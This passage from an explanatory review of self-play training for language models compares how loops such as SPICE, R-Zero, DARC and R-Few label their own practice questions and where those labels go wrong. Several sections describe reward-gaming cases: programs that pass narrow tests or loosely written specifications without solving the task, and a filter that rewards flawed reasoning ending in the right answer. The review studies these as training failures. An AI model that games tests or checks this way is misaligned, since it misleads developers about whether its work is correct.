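Without execution, the proposer's predictions were a mix of true and false labels. In the first round of one run, 22 of its 60 predictions on rounding tasks were right, 14 contained the rounding mistake, and 24 were wrong in some other way. The true labels may explain why the unchecked predictions still reduced three of the four error rates.

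### Corrections that bring new mistakes

When the model stopped misreading "at most", it began to make a different mistake, counting the nearest number above the limit as well. Asked how many numbers in [3, 9, 8, 2] are at most 7, it might now include 8 and answer 3. The old misreading gave the correct answer, 2. In one response, the model listed 17 among the prices that were at most 16.

Chauhan and colleagues measured this on lists that didn't contain the limit. In the fastest run, the share of answers that were too high rose from 7% to 38% after three rounds and 46% after six. It reached 18% to 24% in the other three runs with independent labels, and stayed at or below 7% with the model's own labels and in the control. A developer who tested only lists containing the limit would have seen accuracy rise to 88% and missed the new mistake.

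The training tasks may explain this. Only 4 of the 10,924 "at most" tasks had a list that didn't contain the limit, so nearly every correction amounted to counting the limit as well. When the list contains the limit, the correct rule gives the same answer as a rule that counts everything up to the nearest number at or above the limit.

The filter may have contributed, because it checks only the final answer. Of the 840 training solutions the researchers could analyse, 11% listed a number above the limit and still ended with the right count. The loop rewarded that reasoning along with the answer. The planted examples could also be responsible, since they all had the limit in the list.

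The Python corrections sometimes had similar side effects. For example, the remainder when −90 is divided by 9 is 0, but after training on executed labels, the model answered 29% to 38% of such questions with the divisor (here, 9), up from 10%. In one run the control showed a weaker form of this mistake, so the corrections can't be its only cause.

### Asking for the missing tasks

Chauhan and colleagues tried to fill the gap by asking the proposer for lists that didn't contain the limit, but every list in the 2,061 tasks they could check contained it. The original model wrote suitable lists in 27% of its tasks, so the planting probably caused the planted model's failure to write any.

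Both models often changed the question instead, sometimes by adding that "the cap value itself does not count". With that clause, the true answer for [3, 7, 9, 7, 2] is 2. The proposer has written the misreading into the question, so any independent program that follows the question also prints 2.

These experiments are small. They cover one model, three to six rounds and, for the two phrases, between 76 and 466 training examples per round. The independent labels had an effect in the same direction in all four runs, but its size varied too much to predict how quickly a larger loop would correct a mistake.

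### Proving that a program meets its specification

Tests check a program on particular inputs, while a formal verifier tries to prove that it works on every permitted input. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this stronger check. Its proposer writes a formal specification, which states what inputs a function accepts and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the function in the programming language Rust, along with any extra statements the proof needs. The verifier, Verus, accepts the code only if it can prove that the function meets the specification.

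A program can pass tests without solving the problem. Wilf and colleagues give the example of a function that should recognize prime numbers. If the only test is the number 3, a program that returns "true" for 3 and "false" for everything else will pass. That program could not be proved correct, provided the specification defined prime numbers correctly.

But the model also writes the specification, and a proof shows only that the program meets that specification. In one of Wilf and colleagues' examples, a function that finds the largest number in a list must return a result that is at least as large as every number in the list and that appears in the list. If a proposer left out the second requirement, a function that always returned the largest integer Rust can store would have a valid proof. Likewise, if a proposer specified a count of numbers "less than 7" instead of the intended "at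 most 7", programs that answer 2 would have valid proofs.

Unlike in the loop with the misread phrases, the solver here is given the same specification that Verus checks, so a correct proof always earns its reward for a true statement about the program. Mistakes in the specification make the solver practice on trivial or unintended problems, but they don't produce false labels.

Verus can also reject correct programs when it can't complete a proof. Wilf and colleagues therefore fine-tune the solver on accepted programs instead of using GRPO, which would penalize the rejected ones.

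On verified versions of the programming benchmarks MBPP and HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct succeeded in 25.3% and 16.2% of its attempts after training with the full loop. Both rates were 11.0% when it trained only on verified solutions to the starting problems. When the loop kept proposing problems but the model trained on every solution, whether or not Verus accepted it, the rates were 11.3% and 7.8%. Without verification, then, the additional problems gave no clear benefit on MBPP and lowered the success rate on HumanEval.

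### Writing the question from the program

Writing the program before the final question can also reduce mismatches. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) uses this order to prepare Qwen3-8B for a single hard programming problem. The proposer writes easier practice problems related to the target, and the solver trains on them with GRPO before it attempts the target.

For each practice problem, the proposer first drafts a question and a reference program that solves it. The model then receives the program and writes a new question for it, with an example and test inputs. The executor runs the reference program on those inputs to get the expected outputs. The solver sees the new question and the example but not the program, and earns a reward of 1 only if its own program passes all ten hidden tests.

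The labels therefore come from the proposer's own program, as in Chauhan and colleagues' correlated key, but the question is more likely to match the program. If the first draft says "at most 7" and the program counts numbers below 7, the second step can change the wording to "below 7", which makes the label true. This works when the mismatch comes from a slip in the program, but it may not work when the model misunderstands the phrase. A model that thinks "at most" means "below" could describe a program that counts numbers below 7 as counting numbers "at most 7". Yoshiyama and colleagues track rejected problems, rewards and the variety of the programs, but not how often a question matches its program.

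They report that training raised the share of correct solutions to the target problems by 35 percentage points when no check on those solutions was available. The gain came from problems that the untrained model had solved in more than 10% of its attempts, with almost no improvement on those it had solved less often. This resembles Chauhan and colleagues' third condition, although the loop never trains on the target itself.

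Test-Time Self-Play also helped when the correct solution was not the model's most common one. A vote that groups programs by their outputs did slightly better than Test-Time Self-Play when the correct group was the largest, but its accuracy dropped sharply, below that of Test-Time Self-Play, when the correct group was the second largest.

### Executed checks as extra votes

Execution plays a smaller part in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, which modifies the majority vote in TTRL. A small language model turns the reasoning in each of 64 responses into a Python program and runs it. If the program's output matches the response's final answer, the response typically gets five votes instead of one.

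Suppose 30 responses give a wrong answer and 20 give the right one. An ordinary vote would choose the wrong answer. If the check confirms 4 of the 30 and 10 of the 20, and each confirmed response counts as five votes, the wrong answer gets 26 + 4 × 5 = 46 votes and the right answer gets 10 + 10 × 5 = 60.

Running code can expose an arithmetic slip, but code that faithfully implements a wrong formula will confirm the wrong result. Translating the formula into code can also introduce errors.

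The checks were quite unreliable. On Qwen3-4B's responses, the verdicts were right 75% of the time, but only 38% of the confirmed responses were correct, and the check confirmed only 41% of the correct ones. These figures imply that about 20% of all responses were correct, so a check that rejected everything would have been right about 80% of the time. Still, confirmed responses were about twice as likely to be correct as the average response. This helps explain why extra votes worked better than discarding every unconfirmed response.

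### Do executed labels lead to better scores?

The R-Zero paper, by Huang and colleagues, compares R-Zero, which labels answers by vote, with Absolute Zero, which labels them by running code. The table shows the average scores the paper reports for four base models on seven mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

| Base model | Mathematics, R-Zero | Mathematics, Absolute Zero | General, R-Zero | General, Absolute Zero |
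|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.93 | 46.42 | 31.15 | 29.33 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.72 | 52.68 | 34.50 | 34.40 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 29.32 | 27.23 | 11.12 | 16.03 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 38.52 | 36.60 | 23.00 | 18.40 |

R-Zero leads on mathematics with all four models, even though Gemini agreed with only about half of its third-round labels for Qwen3-4B-Base. So a loop with many wrong labels can produce a model that does at least as well on these tests as one trained on labels from running code. The wrong labels may still have hurt R-Zero. It practises competition mathematics, which closely resembles the tests, while Absolute Zero practises Python puzzles, and that advantage could outweigh the damage.

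The ranking also depends on who runs the comparison and which tests they use. SPICE, whose method takes its labels from documents, reran both methods on a broader set of tests and reports averages of 39.5 for R-Zero and 40.7 for Absolute Zero. In R-Zero's own comparison, the Minerva benchmark alone accounts for almost half of the 3.5-point lead on Qwen3-4B-Base. Neither average shows how many labels were true, since scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the labels, such as better formatting.

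A fairer test of the labels would keep the questions the same and change only the labelling method. Comparing tool-checked votes with ordinary votes comes close, because both versions train on the same benchmark questions. Tool-checked votes did better in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics benchmarks, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, accuracy was 15.8% with ordinary votes, 18.3% when a language model checked the responses without running code, and 20.8% when it ran code. Running code therefore accounted for about half of the gain in that case.

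The gain was much larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Once the verifier has translated such a puzzle into formal logic, a program can check every condition. Ordinary votes lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while votes with the logic check raised it to 78.5%.

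## Do documents or a few human examples keep the answers true?

Running code can't show where an engineer was born or why a treatment failed, but a loop can take its labels for such questions from documents. The best-known loop of this kind is *SPICE*, which Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) built at Meta. Another option is to keep voted labels and mix in a small set of questions with known answers, as Yu, Liang and colleagues do in R-Few.

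### SPICE, step by step

In SPICE, one model plays both roles. The questions come from a collection of 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical, cut into passages of up to 5,992 tokens. The proposer reads a passage and decides whether it suits a multiple-choice question with four options or a question with a short answer, such as a number or a name. It then writes the question and extracts the answer from the passage to use as the label. The proposer is instructed to write a question that connects several pieces of information and makes sense to someone who has never seen the passage.

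The solver sees only the question and answers it eight times. A program compares each answer with the label and records 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The proposer's reward depends on the variance of these eight results, which is p(1 − p) if p is the share of matches:

proposer reward = exp(−(variance − 0.25)² / 0.02)

| Responses matching the label | Variance | Proposer reward |
|---|---|---|
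| 4 of 8 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.1875 | 0.82 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.109 | 0.37 |
| 8 of 8, or none | 0 | 0.04 |

The proposer loses 0.1 of reward for an invalid question, but "valid" means only that the output has the right format and a program can parse it. The solver then trains on one valid question per passage, with a reward of 1 for each match.

Like R-Zero's frontier reward, this reward does not depend on whether the label is true. Multiple-choice questions make this worse, because a solver that guesses at random among four options matches the label a quarter of the time, which gives the proposer an average reward of about 0.68. The proposer can therefore do well with a question the solver cannot work out, or with one that has the wrong option marked correct.

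### An anchor and a knowledge gap

In SPICE, the proposer can copy an answer from the document instead of recalling it, which grounds the label in the text. The document also gives the proposer knowledge that the solver lacks, which Liu and colleagues call information asymmetry.

They argue that self-play without documents fails for two reasons. First, errors in the questions and answers compound as the model trains on its own unverified output, and they cite the decline in R-Zero's label accuracy. Second, because both roles know the same things, the proposer can't pose a real challenge and drifts towards simpler, more repetitive questions. R-Zero tends to write the same few types of question, which fits the second argument.

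A loop can have one of these benefits without the other. In *SPELL*, a self-play method for long texts, the solver also reads the documents, so they anchor the answer but give the proposer no advantage over the solver. In PasoDoble, only the proposer sees the passage, but it composes the answer itself, so the passage anchors the label less firmly. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another variant, SCOPE, which takes questions on open-ended tasks from documents but has a frozen copy of the base model write the grading criteria and grade the responses.

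### The eclipse question

Liu and colleagues print two questions that the proposer wrote about the same passage at different points in training. The passage gives the diameters of the Sun (1,391,000 km) and the Moon (3,475 km) and the distance from the Earth to the Sun (149,600,000 km). It also explains that in a solar eclipse the Moon must appear as large as the Sun.

At step 50, the proposer writes a question about the diameter of the Moon and copies the answer from the passage. By step 480, it writes one about an alien planet whose moon is 3,475 km wide, orbits at 374,000 km and produces perfect eclipses. The planet's star is as wide as the Sun, and the solver has to choose the planet's distance from the star from four options, with 149,600,000 km labeled as the correct answer.

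Two objects appear equally large when the ratio of diameter to distance is the same for both, so

3,475 / 374,000 = 1,391,000 / distance

The distance is 1,391,000 × 374,000 / 3,475, or about 149.7 million km. This is within 0.1% of the label, so the label is correct.

The passage gives the two diameters, the condition for an eclipse and the figure of 149,600,000 km. But the moon's distance of 374,000 km doesn't appear in the passage as printed, so the proposer had to supply a distance that would lead to the figure in the text. If it had written 187,000 km, the correct answer would have been about 74.9 million km, which is close to one of the other options. The label would then have been the wrong answer to the question, even though it was a true figure copied accurately from a reliable document.

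The multiple-choice format also helped here. If the question had asked for a number, a solver that correctly calculated 149,707,626 km would probably have received no reward, because the checker tests whether answers are equivalent, not whether they are close.

The step-50 question's label is more likely to be correct, but the proposer gets little reward for that question once the solver knows the Moon's diameter. The reward pushes the proposer towards questions that need several steps of reasoning, and the document supports fewer of those steps.

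### Truer labels or better practice?

Liu and colleagues tested SPICE on eleven mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. The average score rose from 35.8 to 44.9 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 43.0 to 48.7 for Qwen3-8B-Base. In a separate comparison on the 4B model, the loop reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, gains of 8.1 and 4.9 points over the base model.

Removing the documents changes the labels, the range of topics and the proposer's knowledge all at once, so the remaining 3.2 points can't be attributed to more accurate labels. Liu and colleagues did not audit the labels. They found that a fixed solver's pass rate, which measures how often its answers match the proposer's labels, fell from 55% to 35% with later proposers. They took this as a sign of harder questions, but less accurate labels would also lower the pass rate.

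Two other comparisons suggest that label accuracy was not the main source of the gain. When a much larger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, read the documents and wrote the questions without any training, the 4B solver reached only 43.0. The larger model presumably made fewer labeling mistakes, but it didn't adapt its questions to the solver. The choice of documents also had a large effect. With only mathematical documents, the solver averaged 53.4 on mathematics and 29.8 on general reasoning, and with only general documents it averaged 44.4 and 37.0.

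Auditing labels round by round is practical when reference answers exist. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) checked its self-made labels against such answers after training. On tasks in the command language Bash, the accuracy of its better type of label fell from 90.6% in the first round to 80.6% in the third.

*DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) comes closest to separating the labels from the questions. Its proposer trains first, against a solver that doesn't change, and then writes a fixed set of multiple-choice questions from documents. To label a question, a copy of the current solver reads the document and answers eight times, and the most common answer becomes the label if at least three responses give it. The solver itself then trains on the question without seeing the document.

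DARC raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on nine benchmarks from 41.9 to 52.2. When Fan and colleagues took the labels from votes made without the document instead of votes made with it, the average fell from 66.7 to 65.0 on mathematics and from 34.1 to 33.6 on general reasoning. That is a drop of about 1.2 points across the nine benchmarks, or roughly a ninth of the total gain. The rest of the gain didn't depend on showing the document to the model that supplied the labels.

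Much of the gain didn't require questions. Fan and colleagues also trained the 4B model just to predict the next word in the same documents, and its mathematics average rose from 53.1 to 62.9. On the 8B model, this training accounted for a smaller part of the gain, 2.2 points out of 7.8.

Another test may explain why the labels mattered so little. Fan and colleagues compared a model's answers with and without the document on questions where the two differed. Qwen3-4B-Base's answers with the document won only 50.9% of the time overall. When documents exceeded 5,000 tokens, they won only 39.2% of the time, so access to the source made the answers worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that irrelevant text in long documents distracts the model. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers with the document won 53.9% of the time overall. Fan and colleagues don't state where the reference answers for this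 test came from, and answering from a document is a different task from writing a question about it. Still, SPICE's passages can be almost 6,000 tokens long, and its proposer may have the same problem.

### Smaller leads in other tests

SPICE beat R-Zero by less when other teams ran the comparison. One of these teams (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *WIST*) developed a successor to SPICE that uses pages from the open web instead of a fixed collection of documents. The model divides a subject into ever narrower topics, a search engine finds pages on each topic, and the proposer writes questions from them. The table shows average scores, which are comparable only within a row because the teams used different benchmarks.

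| Tests by | R-Zero, 4B | SPICE, 4B | R-Zero, 8B | SPICE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 39.5 | 44.9 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Fan and colleagues | 48.2 | 50.2 | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 40.6 | 41.8 | 45.5 | 46.0 |

The two later teams were testing rivals to SPICE, and both had to rebuild it. The WIST team also trained it for only 50 steps, compared with 640 in the original. Even so, a lead of 0.2 or 0.5 points on the 8B model is small for a method that gives the proposer 20,000 documents.

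Documents should help most in subjects that depend on facts the model doesn't know. WIST trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SPICE on medical documents. The trained model averaged 53.1 on three medical benchmarks, compared with 45.1 for R-Zero and 40.2 for the untrained model. On the 4B model, though, SPICE led R-Zero by only half a point.

*CasePlay* (2026), another successor, trains on 4,281 published medical case reports and finds a smaller benefit. Supervised training first raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average on seven benchmarks from 41.0 to 63.1, and self-play with SPICE then added 0.6 points. Part of the large medical gain in the WIST tests may therefore have come from learning how to answer exam questions, which supervised training can also teach.

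### What a document can't guarantee

A document can be wrong, especially if it comes from the open web. WIST filters out unwanted sites, pages with irrelevant titles, menus, advertisements and duplicates, but none of these filters checks whether a page is true. The filtering raised average scores by 0.5 to 1.7 points compared with only removing the web formatting. WIST beat SPICE on three of the four main models. On the smallest, OctoThinker-3B, WIST scored 24.5 and SPICE scored 25.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to noisy pages, which they expect to mislead small models more easily.

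The model also chooses what to ask about. In the CasePlay experiments, SPICE's questions covered only about a third of the case reports' text, and further training hardly increased that share. CasePlay gives the proposer a specific point from the report for each question, which raised coverage to 42%. Without these points, 64.5% of the proposer's questions were about the diagnosis.

CasePlay also scores each question on how many clues it combines, how much reasoning it needs and how plausible its wrong options are. Among SPICE questions that the solver got right half the time, 31.3% scored 0.6 or less. Adding these scores to the proposer's reward improved the questions and the benchmark results. But the solver is given the proposer's answer when it assigns the scores, and none of the three criteria measures whether that answer is correct.

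An accurate source also does not stop a misreading from spreading between the proposer and the solver. This happened in Dr. Zero, whose proposer also starts from a document. SPICE has the same weakness in principle, because it returns to the same documents during training and both roles share one set of parameters. A misreading that earns the solver a reward can therefore also affect the next question the proposer writes.

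Some errors come from combining several documents. *SPARK* (Park, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns a set of scientific papers into a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and builds the self-play on that. SPARK beat self-play on plain documents, and its lead grew with the number of links a question required. The graph makes the connections explicit, so the proposer doesn't have to infer them as it writes. But a false link in the graph can lead to a wrong label on every question that relies on it.

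*What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026), a benchmark, uses a stricter procedure. A person reads each document and records the answer with a supporting quotation. A check then confirms that the quotation appears in both the source and the extract that the model receives. The benchmark leaves out any item whose answer the text can't settle. It also keeps models out of the labelling because they could share the errors of the model being tested.

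It is impractical for a person to read every question in self-play, but a program could check the quotations. SPICE already prompts the proposer for supporting quotes, and the program could confirm that they appear in the passage. This would catch invented quotes, but it would miss the eclipse question with a distance of 187,000 km because every quote would be genuine.

### R-Few: a few thousand outside examples

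In R-Few, Yu and colleagues keep R-Zero's voted labels and proposer reward but add questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 items gathered from the web. They use a random 1% or 5% of the collection (about 2,300 or 11,600 items). They describe this as human data, although Fan and colleagues note that such collections often rely on stronger models for quality control.

Each time the proposer writes a question, its prompt includes zero to five randomly chosen human examples. With none, the proposer works much as in R-Zero. The solver also trains directly on the human examples, which are mixed with the proposer's questions and weighted more heavily. R-Few keeps only questions from either source that are of medium difficulty for the current solver, with a target range of 30% to 70% correct.

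Examples in the prompt can show the proposer what a complete, well-posed question looks like, which may reduce the number of invalid questions, but they don't affect how the loop labels new ones. Only the human questions in the solver's training set come with labels from outside the loop, and these can contradict a mistake that the votes reward. If the solver tends to drop decimals, for example, it gets no reward for answering 235 to a human question whose answer is 235.69. But if it drops decimals almost every time, it will rarely get that question right, and the difficulty filter will remove the question. Human examples are therefore least likely to correct the solver's most consistent mistakes.

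The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the whole of WebInstruct without self-play.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

On the 8B model, R-Few with 5% of the data slightly outperformed General-Reasoner with all of it. Training the proposer contributed to this result, since the mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0 without it. But Yu and colleagues did not train a solver on the 5% alone, so it's unclear how much of the result came from steering the loop and how much from ordinary training on 11,600 answered questions.

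The variety and length of the proposer's questions served as measures of drift. In R-Zero, a score for the variety of word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It later recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer texts contain more different word pairs. In R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable.

These measures show that the examples kept the questions from degenerating, but stable questions can still have wrong labels. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions from different stages of training to measure how difficult the questions were. Comparing those answers with the voted labels would have given an estimate of label accuracy, as in the R-Zero paper, but they did not report one.

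Later methods such as R-Quest use outside labels more selectively, which may achieve more than adding more human answers. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on human-annotated mathematics problems before giving it DARC's questions. It averaged 66.7 on mathematics, the same as DARC had achieved without the human-annotated problems.
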